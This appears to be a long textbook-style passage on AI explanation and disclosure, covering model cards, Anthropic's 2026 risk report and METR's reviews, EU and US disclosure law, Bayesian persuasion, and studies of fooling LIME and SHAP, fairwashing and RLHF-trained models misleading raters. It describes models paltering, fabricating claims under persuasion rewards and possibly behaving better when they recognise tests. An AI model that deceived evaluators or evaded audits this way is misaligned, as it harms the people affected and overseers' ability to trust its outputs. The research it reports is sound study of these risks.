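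## Reports on a whole model and what the law requires

The developer of a hiring model can test it on thousands of cases and publish its selection rates for each group. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell and colleagues, 2018) proposed a standard document for reporting such results, the model card, so that users and regulators could compare models on fairness as well as accuracy.

### Model cards

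Mitchell and colleagues meant the model card to be a page or two long. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes the card's nine sections, which cover basic details, intended use, factors that may affect performance (such as a person's age or the type of camera), metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats.

One of the two example cards in the original proposal describes a model that detects smiles in photographs. The card gives four error rates, with 95% confidence intervals, for men and women of different ages: how often the model misses a smile, how often it finds one on an unsmiling face, how often the label "smiling" is wrong, and how often the label "not smiling" is wrong. The card shows, for example, that the label "smiling" was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. These rates usually can't all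 be equal across groups, so printing all four is more informative than choosing one. A card like this for the radiograph model would have shown the physician that its scores were too high for women under forty.

However, a card is only as good as the information its author puts in. *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) notes that Mitchell and colleagues recognised this themselves. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 cards from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and found that developers filled in the section on training most consistently, and those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least. Training details help a programmer who wants to adapt the model, but a hospital needs the limitations and test results more. The platform hosts many experimental models, so companies that sell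 to hospitals may fill in their cards more fully.

Liang and colleagues also added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, and found a moderate increase in downloads. The increase gives developers a reason to write cards, but it doesn't show that the cards helped anyone choose a better model. People affected by a model's outputs may get even less from the cards. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) describes a concern that cards are written more for practitioners and regulators than for them.

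### A risk report of 186 pages

Companies that build large language models now publish much longer documents. A system card describes the tests a company ran on a particular model, while a risk report argues for a conclusion about how dangerous the company's models are. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is 186 pages long and covers misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend), the automation of research, and chemical and biological weapons.

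The report's main claims about misalignment express uncertainty in words. One is that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support this one. Experience with earlier models and Anthropic's tests of the current ones each suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately harmful training and a review of the training Anthropic actually used each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely".

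Whether these add up to "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose that "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and that each figure is what someone would conclude from that evidence alone after starting at even odds. The odds are then 0.25 for the first phrase and about 0.54 for the second. If the four pieces of evidence are independent, the odds multiply:

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.54 × 0.54 ≈ 0.018

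That is a probability of about 2%. If they all reflect the same observations, the probability stays at about 20%. Complete independence seems unlikely, because Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If models behave better when they recognise a test, test results for both earlier and current models would be too reassuring.

A report on a whole model would give a hospital or an employer little help in using it. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, points out that the rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low". That matters to a government or to Anthropic's management, but a hospital would probably make the same purchase either way. The hospital needs error rates for its own patients, and an employer needs selection rates for its own applicants. The developer of a general-purpose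 model can't supply those for every use. Bias can also depend on the prompt, as in Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments, so an employer has to test the prompt it will use.

### What the public version left out

Anthropic also produced an internal version of the report, which let outside reviewers see what the public version left out. The reviewers were from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

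The public version left out some examples from the internal version that led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Leaving them out did not change the rating, so it made little difference to readers interested only in whether the July models were dangerous, but it mattered more to readers thinking about the next model. If the risk is low because the models can't do much harm, it may rise as soon as they become more capable. Good monitoring would give some protection even then, but the public version made the monitoring look better than it was.

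The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on the internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but redacted nothing. METR made minor changes without altering its conclusions.

METR had far more access for a second project, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses the redactions and lists which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Readers can see from the list how much they are taking on trust, though they still can't check METR's conclusions.

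A rating can also be right without being well supported. METR (2026) agreed with the February edition of the report that the risk from automated research was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since, including METR's own tests. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small, and its summary had counted a missing answer as a no. For the August edition, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepted that catastrophic risk was low, but added that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which a reader who saw only the "low" rating would not learn.

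### What a company must tell a refused customer

Risk reports are for people who oversee a model, but European law also gives rights to the people the model affects. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), someone subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice decided what this means in February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025), a mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient in an automated assessment.

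In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful, so a plausible story about why companies refuse customers isn't enough. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step in the calculation fails this test, because the customer couldn't use either to understand the decision. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the explanation must enable her to challenge the decision.

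The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell customers how much the result would have changed if their data had been different. In the earlier example, the lender could tell the refused applicant that the model would have approved her loan if her debts had counted against her by 0.2 instead of 0.9. In practice, the lender would have to convert these contributions into an amount of money. She could then check whether the lender had the right figure for her debts, and dispute the decision if it didn't.

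The company could just as well point to her seven minor problems, and the judgment doesn't specify which comparison the company should give. Either would be a counterfactual explanation, which participants in one loan experiment found harder to understand than other formats. Neither would show her whether the model refuses people like her more often than other people.

If a company objects that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must take the matter to an authority or a court, which weighs the competing rights, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). A judge may therefore see details that are withheld from the customer.

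This right mainly applies to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. But the right would not normally apply when a physician weighs a risk score against her own knowledge of the patient.

### Three duties in the EU AI Act

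The AI Act also covers decisions that people make with a model's help. Its strictest rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment. Under the Act, the company that develops a system is the provider, and the organisation that uses it is the deployer.

| Article | Who has the duty | Whom it is meant to help | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Deployer | 2 December 2027 (stand-alone systems) or 2 August 2028 (systems embedded in products) |
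| 14 | Provider and deployer | The person overseeing the system | Same dates as Article 13 |
| 86 | Deployer | The person affected by a decision | Probably 2 August 2026, with little effect before December 2027 |

Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new date for stand-alone systems, and Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, gives both new dates. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not change. Article 86 appears to have kept that date, because it is outside the chapter that contains the postponed duties. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are in that chapter. Until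 those rules apply, a deployer could argue that no system counts as high-risk.

Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover its intended purpose, accuracy, known risks and limitations, and, when appropriate, its performance for specific groups. These instructions are close to a legally required model card. Article 13 requires an explanation of each output only where the system can provide one. The duty relies on someone at the deploying organisation being able to turn test results into rules for staff. A large hospital may employ a statistician who can do this, but a small employer probably doesn't.

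Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The hospital experiment with deliberately biased models shows how hard this is, because the clinicians could override every prediction but needed to know when to do so.

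Under Article 86, a person can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must significantly affect her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. A rejected job applicant might learn that software ranked her fortieth, that a recruiter interviewed the top ten, and that she lacked a required licence. If the deployer was wrong about the licence, she could contest that. She might not learn why the software ranked her fortieth, because the article requires the deployer to explain the decision and the system's part in it, but not the model's internal reasons.

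The biopsy patient would probably have no such right. Article 86 covers most of the uses in one of the Act's lists, including hiring, education and credit. Models that read radiographs are usually regulated as medical devices, which aren't on that list.

### The US rule on clinical decision software

The United States is about to remove its closest equivalent to Article 13. Since January 2025, developers of federally certified health-record software have had to give users information about the predictive tools they supply with it, such as sepsis alerts. The rule, known as HTI-1, lists 31 "source attributes" for each tool, including its funding, intended use, training data, validation and known risks. Users must be able to reach a plain-language description from within the software, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). The rule has a wide reach because more than 96% of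 US hospitals use certified products, according to the National Law Review.

The office in charge of certification removed the requirement in a new rule, HTI-5, which it published in October 2026. It had proposed cutting 34 of the programme's 60 criteria and ended up cutting 14, but it kept the plan to drop the attributes. According to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, most of HTI-5 takes effect on 28 December 2026, so the old requirement still applies in early December.

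Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports the office's reasons, which were that clinicians rarely opened the descriptions while treating patients, that compliance was a burden that discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination. The government expects to save $1.55 billion, but that estimate covers all of HTI-5, so it doesn't show what the descriptions cost.

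Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that HTI-1 was meant to help users judge for themselves whether a tool was fair, valid and effective. The office is probably right that physicians don't do this at the bedside, but Nonalgorithmic and some of the public comments make a stronger argument, that the real readers were the hospital committees that buy and monitor software. If a committee learned that scores were too high for women under forty, it could have them corrected once, and no physician would need to read about the problem.

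From 28 December, a hospital that wants this information will have to ask for it in its contract. The hospital may need the information to comply with the rule against discrimination, which requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their tools use inputs such as race or sex. Under HTI-1, developers had to disclose the use of demographic data.

The FDA will not fill the whole gap, because many of these tools fall outside its review. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision software from regulation as a medical device if a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on them. This is realistic for a warning that two drugs interact, since she can look up the interaction, but much less so for a neural network that gives a sepsis score without a reason. Software that analyses medical images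 can't use the exemption, so the FDA would still regulate the radiograph model.

Hospitals can also learn about a tool by recording what their staff do with its output. Nonalgorithmic gives an example from a Medicare pilot that uses AI to help decide in advance whether to pay for treatments. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. If the clinicians left the AI's approvals alone, they approved 58% of the requests it had not (22 of every 38). A cautious system might pass every doubtful request to a person, so these were not necessarily errors by the AI. To show whether they were, the record would also need to include the reason for each decision and whether the system had advised refusal or only asked for a review.

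## True statements chosen to persuade

Disclosure rules still leave a company some choice about what to tell people. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that unfairly prefers one demographic group. A rejected applicant would have got the loan if she had belonged to that group or had twice the income. The bank can hide its bias by mentioning only her income.

An explanation can mislead because it is false, selective, or worded to sway the reader. In the biopsy example, a false explanation would attribute the score to a shadow on the lung when the model had used the word "portable". A selective one would correctly report the shadow but omit that the model's scores are too high for women under forty. A third might include both facts but call the shadow "alarming". Tests of faithfulness can detect the false explanation, but not the omission or the loaded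 word.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, use the term "paltering" for literally true statements meant to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human persuaders made true but misleading statements in 25% of conversations and language models in 37%, but only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained such statements but no outright falsehood. These persuaders were free to lie, whereas a company that could be sued for a false statement has more reason to stick to true ones.

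### Persuading someone who knows the rule

Selective information can influence even a perfectly rational person who knows how the sender selects it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor and a judge, and its numbers also fit the biopsy example. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients have the disease, and the physician orders a biopsy whenever the probability of disease is at least 50%. Without more information, she would order none.

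A company that earns money from every biopsy runs the interpreter. It announces that it will recommend a biopsy for every patient with the disease and for 3 in 7 of those without it, and it keeps to this rule. It therefore recommends biopsies for 300 sick patients and 300 healthy ones:

probability of disease after a recommendation = 300 ÷ (300 + 300) = 50%

The physician follows every recommendation and orders 600 biopsies, twice as many as under full honesty. The company can truthfully advertise that it never misses a case. This table compares other rules, using the earlier payoffs of 1 for a biopsy that finds the disease, 0 for one that doesn't and 0.5 for no biopsy.

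| Healthy patients recommended for biopsy | Probability of disease after a recommendation | Biopsies ordered | Physician's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 300 | 0.65 |
| 2 in 7 | 60% | 500 | 0.55 |
| 3 in 7 | 50% | 600 | 0.50 |
| 4 in 7 | 43% | 0 | 0.50 |

Under the company's preferred rule, the physician does no better than if she ignored it and never ordered a biopsy. The company gets all the benefit of the information.

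The example assumes that both sides agree on the 30%, that the physician acts when she is exactly at her threshold, and that the company knows that threshold. If the threshold were really 55%, the same rule would produce no biopsies. Robertson similarly notes that a prosecutor cannot persuade an especially loss-averse judge if he underestimates the judge's aversion.

The company must also be bound by its rule. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* examines senders who sometimes break theirs. Suppose the company ignores its rule for a random tenth of patients and recommends a biopsy for all of them. The recommendations then cover 300 sick patients and 340 healthy ones, so the probability that a recommended patient is sick falls to 47%. A physician who knows the company does this orders no biopsies.

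Frechette (2017) classifies such situations by whether the sender is committed to a rule and whether the receiver can verify the messages. If the company were not committed to a rule and the physician could not verify its messages, it would recommend a biopsy for everyone, and she would learn nothing. If the company were not committed to a rule but could prove that a patient was sick, the physician could take its silence as a sign that the patient was healthy and order only the 300 useful biopsies.

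She can also protect herself by checking the recommendations. If she can examine the evidence behind each one, she will reject the 300 that are wrong. Even weak evidence of her own could help, because the recommendation leaves her exactly at her threshold and any sign that the patient is healthy takes her below it. She needs to ask about the patient rather than how often the company recommends unnecessary biopsies, which she already knows.

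### Making an unfair model look fair

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a company could control an explanation even when an auditor produces it herself with LIME or SHAP. Both methods rely on altered copies of a case, which often don't resemble real data, so Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognise them. They then built classifiers that decided real cases by race or gender alone but switched to harmless features for the altered copies.

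The auditor would see a list of features with a harmless one at the top. In tests on criminal defendants' data, LIME ranked the harmless feature first in every case. SHAP was harder to fool: the attack moved race out of first place for 84% of defendants when the classifier used one harmless feature as cover, and for 67% when it used two. The classifiers built to fool SHAP also lost some of their bias, because the detector misclassified some real cases as altered copies. Their decisions matched those of the original biased classifier for 91% of defendants, but for only 75% of cases in a dataset about crime in different communities.

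The attack fails if the detector is inaccurate, and classifiers built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a method intended to resist the attack. An auditor with real cases could have exposed the classifier that fooled LIME more simply, by comparing its predictions by race, because it gave all black defendants one prediction and everyone else the other.

A company can also keep an unfair model and show people a fairer substitute. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) presents a program that searches for short lists of rules that mostly match a model's decisions but treat groups more equally. In one test, a model predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year, and its rates of positive predictions for men and women differed by 13 percentage points. The best list of rules agreed with the model on 91% of people but had a gap of 5.8 points. In a test on predictions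 of reoffending, the gap between racial groups was 17 points for the model and 8 for the rules, which agreed with the model on 75% of people.

Someone who complained would see only the substitute rules. The program could also tailor these rules to one person. For each of the 2,634 women tested in the income data, it found rules that gave her the same unfavourable result as the model and showed no gender gap among similar people.

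The substitute explanations matched the model slightly less well on new people, which might make them detectable. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) still expect detection to be difficult because, in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, they found that such explanations can also justify later decisions and carry over to other models. They propose measuring how much unfairness varies among all the explanations that closely match a model. If the gaps range from 3 to 15 points, a single explanation with a 5-point gap proves little. People who can pool the model's actual decisions can instead measure the 13-point gap directly.

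Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether a substitute explanation can win people's trust in a model. They asked 47 law students which facts a model for bail decisions should use. The students most objected to race and gender, and most wanted previous time in jail and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the facts the students most wanted. They showed 41 of the students either the model's own rules or one of three explanations, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

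| What students saw | Agreement with the model | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the wanted facts | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but the differences between groups were very large. The most trusted explanation predicted the model's output almost perfectly but gave false reasons for it, because other features served as proxies for race and gender. The students had even read a warning that the explanations showed only correlations.

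Asking questions seemed to help the other six students. Their software let them explore the model, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. Six people is too few for a reliable estimate, but the result makes sense because students who choose the questions can ask about features a company would prefer to omit.

### Persuasive wording

A company might also keep the facts the same but change how it presents them. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich and colleagues report an experiment with 320 people. Half judged from census data whether a person earned more than a certain amount, and the other half judged from school records whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. A quarter saw only the prediction, and the rest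 also read an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each person made 20 judgments and learned after each one whether it was right.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (p = 0.44), although the researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would increase reliance and reduce accuracy. The explanations also had no substantial effect on how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. People who read neutral explanations followed the predictions significantly more often than people who saw only the prediction. The increase for persuasive explanations fell just short of significance, and reliance tapered off with the extreme style, perhaps because people found it less convincing.

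In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, reliance rose for both right and wrong predictions. The increase for wrong ones was apparently large enough to cancel out the benefit of relying more on right ones, which may be why accuracy didn't improve.

People also responded more slowly after reading the extremely persuasive explanations. About 23% of people given either kind of persuasive explanation were more accurate than the model, compared with about 31% of those given neutral explanations or none, but this difference could be due to chance.

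The experiment suggests that adding a fluent explanation may matter more than making it forceful. But each explanation was a single message, and GPT-4o was arguing for its own prediction, not trying to deceive anyone. Marusich and colleagues cite work by Danry and colleagues in which deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones.

### Training for approval

A model may become more persuasive without anyone intending it. Developers commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training favours answers with high predicted ratings. If raters can't tell right answers from convincing but wrong ones, training may reward both equally.

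Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported this effect in small models that answered questions about long passages or wrote programs. After training, people approved the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although it was barely more correct. In one experiment with passages, people accepted 65% of wrong answers after training, up from 41% before. The trained models cherry-picked quotations, invented convincing evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

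Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems with the setup in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The software had cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from them. The model that predicted ratings never received the passages, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. After they fixed these problems in one experiment and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

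Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with people, and they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. But their result suggests that this incentive matters less when raters have the evidence, because a correct answer can then earn a high rating.

The effect was stronger when Liang and colleagues trained a small model to satisfy users in a simulated shop. When the model had no information about whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, training raised the share of answers claiming that it did from 21% to 85%. When the model had information that the feature was missing, the share rose from 12% to 68%. The researchers concluded that the model had mainly become less committed to reporting the facts, rather than confused about them. Paltering also became more frequent and more harmful.

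Training can also reward persuasion directly. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) found that such training made even small models significantly more persuasive in games based on Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), one model acted as the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey and was rewarded for making another model, the juror, more likely to convict. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor has to report his findings honestly, but this reward did not require honesty. Against a sceptical juror, the model invented about one claim per game before training and more than six afterwards.

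Logical arguments were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, so lying was not the only way to succeed. Wei and colleagues got the best balance between persuasion and honesty by combining guidance on honest strategies with penalties for dishonest ones. Training the model to recognise fabrications did not reliably help.

People may respond differently from a model acting as a juror. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), training a model on persuasive examples increased its effect on people's attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations, but further training on preferences did not increase it further. The evidence that training on approval makes models mislead people is therefore weaker than the evidence that rewarding persuasion or user satisfaction makes them say false things.

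### Audits, opponents and fixed formats

An outside auditor can catch many of these tricks if she has the model's decisions as well as its explanations. She should test real cases the company has decided, because a model may treat artificial cases differently. She should also keep secret which explanation method she will use until the company has submitted the model, since a model designed to mislead LIME may not mislead SHAP.

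A second interpreter with the opposite aim could supply what the first one omits. For example, an insurer that saves money on every avoided biopsy could show the physician evidence that a patient is healthy, which would expose all 300 unnecessary recommendations. This works only if the insurer has the same evidence as the company and the physician can verify what it shows her. Otherwise, she just has another party trying to persuade her. Wen and colleagues list debate between language models among the methods for helping human evaluators, but noted in 2024 that researchers had tested few of these methods on subtle, misleading errors.

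Fixed reporting formats reduce the interpreter's freedom to choose what to report. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention two existing disclosure rules: US prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the accused, and major medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before they enrol anyone. But a duty to disclose every finding isn't enough, because the prosecutor in their example obeys that duty and still wins 60% of the time by choosing what to investigate. A format for AI explanations would also have to specify what to measure, such as the four counts for each group needed to calculate a model's error rates.

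A fixed format may also leave out something a particular person needs. If lenders had to name only the largest factor, for example, the refused applicant would not learn about the seven minor problems.

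## What an explanation can add to a decision

Leaving information out of a message does harm only if the information would have changed what someone did. Decision theory can quantify that harm, and Guo and colleagues use it to measure the value of an explanation. They find that an explanation computed from a model's inputs and prediction has no value to an ideal decision-maker who already has both. Such explanations can therefore help only where people fall short of this ideal.

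### The value of information

A decision problem has actions, states, a utility and signals. The physician's actions are to order a biopsy or not. The states are that the patient has the disease or doesn't. The utility is the payoff for each combination of action and state, which is still 1 or 0 for a biopsy and 0.5 for no biopsy. Signals are whatever she can observe before choosing, such as the radiograph, the score and an explanation.

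The ideal agent in this theory knows the joint distribution, meaning how often each combination of signals and states occurs. From the signals, the agent works out the probability of disease and then chooses the action with the higher average payoff. The value of information is the resulting gain:

value of a signal = ideal agent's average payoff with the signal − average payoff without it

Suppose 400 of 1,000 patients have the disease. A calibrated model gives half of the patients a score of 0.62 and the other half 0.18. Without the score, the best policy is to biopsy nobody, which gives an average payoff of 0.50. With the score, the agent biopsies the high-scoring half and the average payoff rises to 0.56, so the score is worth 0.06. Knowing exactly who was sick would be worth 0.20.

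An explanation can split the 500 high-scoring patients into two groups. For 300 of them, it attributes the score mainly to a shadow on the lung, and 80% of these patients have the disease. For the other 200, it gives a different reason, and only 35% have it. An agent with both the score and the explanation biopsies only the 300 patients with the shadow and earns 0.59, so the explanation adds 0.03.

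### Why an ideal agent needs no explanation

The extra 0.03 disappears if the agent also has the radiograph and everything else the model used. Guo and colleagues prove that for any explanation computed from the features and the prediction:

payoff with features, prediction and explanation = payoff with features and prediction

The proof uses a theorem that David Blackwell published in the 1950s. If someone can produce one signal from another without knowing the true state, the produced signal can't be worth more than the original in any decision. An agent with the features and the prediction can work out the explanation, so receiving it can't raise the agent's payoff. It can't lower the payoff either, because the agent can ignore it. LIME's random choice of patches doesn't change this result, because the choice doesn't depend on whether the patient is sick. By the same argument, even the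 score is redundant for an ideal agent who has all of the model's inputs.

The result holds even when the physician has information the model lacks, as with the scar from an old operation. An ideal physician would already know how the model's scores respond to shadows, so she would not need to be told that this shadow had raised the score. A real physician doesn't know this, so the explanation helps her.

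### Where real physicians fall short of the ideal

Some physicians don't see the model's inputs. At Duke, for example, the emergency physician hears a risk category over the telephone. An explanation can give these physicians facts about the patient. It should include the values of the important inputs as well as their names, since "nodule, 12 millimetres" is more useful than "nodule".

Guo and colleagues also consider someone who sees the inputs but knows nothing about how the features or the model's predictions relate to the disease. She has no basis for judging either the score or a heatmap. She needs information about the outcome, such as the probability that the prediction is right or the error rate for women under forty. Even a figure that is the same for every patient can help, because a physician who learns that the model is often wrong can give more weight to her own observations.

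A physician may also have all the information and be unable to process it. A heatmap can draw her attention to a faint shadow she has overlooked. If she is short of time, it can also let her quickly check the score and discount it if it rests on a label in the corner of the image.

In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) study programs that point out a few facts about each case to readers with limited attention, without making a prediction. They simulated these readers using data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul. Choosing up to ten features to suit each home cut the readers' loss by more than half compared with always showing the same features. It also worked better than showing all 43, because extra facts can mislead such readers more than they help.

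Which facts a program should show depends on how readers interpret the selection. A sophisticated reader considers why the program chose those facts, while a naive reader takes them at face value. A program designed for sophisticated readers can do arbitrarily badly with naive ones, so Guo and Spiess recommend designing for naive readers. They also point out that the facts remain true even if an unreliable language model selects them, whereas a written summary may not be true.

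### Three values of an explanation

Guo and colleagues define three quantities and illustrate them with a public collection of chest radiographs.

| Quantity | What it compares | Result for the radiographs |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical value | An ideal agent with all the features and one with no signals | About 0.12 |
| Human-complementary value | An ideal agent with all the features and one who has only people's unaided decisions | About 0.12 |
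| Behavioural value | Real people with the explanation and without it | Not measured |

The theoretical value is the same for every explanation because it depends only on the decision problem. It measures how much anyone could gain by telling patients apart. Here that gain is roughly 25% of the baseline payoff, so explanations have some room to help. If it had been close to zero, there would have been little reason to test any explanation on this decision.

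The researchers compared explanations by calculating how much an ideal agent would gain from each one alone. The agent would gain more from examples of similar patients than from LIME or SHAP, but much less than 0.12 from any type. Most of the useful information was still in the radiographs, so a physician would have to use the explanation to get more information from the image.

No physician made the decisions in this example. The researchers generated them by applying a rule to radiology reports, and they used blood tests for heart problems to define who had the disease. The example therefore demonstrates the method but gives little evidence of how much real physicians miss, even though the human-complementary value seems to show that people were missing almost everything.

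Guo and colleagues also used the method to reanalyse a study in which people judged whether product reviews were positive. They found that the explanations contained almost no information that people's own judgments didn't already reflect. They argue that doing this calculation in advance would have predicted the study's disappointing results.

An interpreter could concentrate on what people tend to miss. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts SHAP to show how each feature affects the value of the information that people leave unused in their decisions. In the paper's experiment, showing people this alongside an ordinary SHAP explanation reduced their errors more than SHAP alone did. *ComplLLM* (2026) applies a similar idea to text by training a language model to explain signals that the existing decision-maker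 has not used.

### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

People can lose some of the available value by following a model too often or too rarely, which Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) call reliance loss in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They can also lose value by following it the right number of times but in the wrong cases, which the paper calls discrimination loss.

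Suppose a physician and a model give opposite yes/no answers for 100 patients. Sixty of these cases are of a recognisable kind, and in those the model is right 80% of the time. In the other 40, the physician is right 80% of the time. This table shows how many answers would be right under different policies.

| Policy | Times the model is followed | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the model | 100 | 56 |
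| Ideal choice | 60 | 80 |
| Best possible choice when following the model 70 times | 70 | 74 |
| What the physician does | 70 | 62 |

The physician follows the model in 10 more cases than she should. Even if she chose perfectly which cases to follow it in, she would lose 6 right answers this way, which is her reliance loss. She loses another 12 because she follows the model in only 50 of the 60 cases where it is stronger, and in 20 of the 40 where she is stronger. Advice to trust the model less could recover at most the 6. To recover the 12, she needs to know whether she or the model is stronger in each case.

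The 2024 paper evaluates reliance by what a person could have known at the time, because the usual definition of appropriate reliance counts following any wrong recommendation as a mistake. In this example, even the ideal policy follows 12 wrong recommendations, since relying on the model was the better choice in those cases on the information available.

The researchers reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that used questions from a law-school admission test. Participants relied on the AI too much, as the original study had suspected, but this reduced their performance far less than following the AI on the wrong questions. In a study of fake hotel reviews by Lai and Tan, people who were told the model's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than people who saw heatmaps, and about the same reliance loss. The AI in that study was so much better than the participants that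 even an ideal combination of the two would hardly have outperformed the AI alone.

For their main estimates, the researchers assume that the experimental data fully show when each side is right, which can make the ideal look better than anyone could achieve. They report that a more cautious method led to the same conclusions.

### When a team can beat its better member

Two weak pieces of evidence can be strong together. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The physician and the AI each flag 70% of sick patients and 1% of healthy ones. The probability of disease is only 6.5% after one flag, but 83.1% after flags from both. With a threshold of 50%, only the two flags together would justify a biopsy.

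This works because the two make their errors independently. If both flags come from the same shadow, the second adds little, and a physician who treats them as independent counts the shadow twice. Amin and colleagues show that for common measures of error:

gain from AI help = value of the AI's new information − loss from misusing it

An ideal physician never misuses the AI's information, so it can't make her decisions worse. For a physician who double-counts the evidence she shares with the AI, the result depends on the overlap, which is the share of the AI's evidence that she already has. The AI always helps her if the overlap is below one half, but a weak AI makes her decisions worse if the overlap is above one half.

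In their model, precision measures how much evidence a person or an AI has. Suppose the physician's own evidence is as precise as what everyone knew beforehand, and the overlap is two thirds. The AI then helps her only if it has at least two thirds of her precision. Once it has more than about 1.1 times her precision, it does better alone than she does with its help. If the overlap is above three quarters, the pair can never do better than the better of the two alone. An explanation could widen the range in which the pair does better than either alone. If the interpreter reports that the score rests on a shadow the physician has already noticed, she knows not to count the shadow again.

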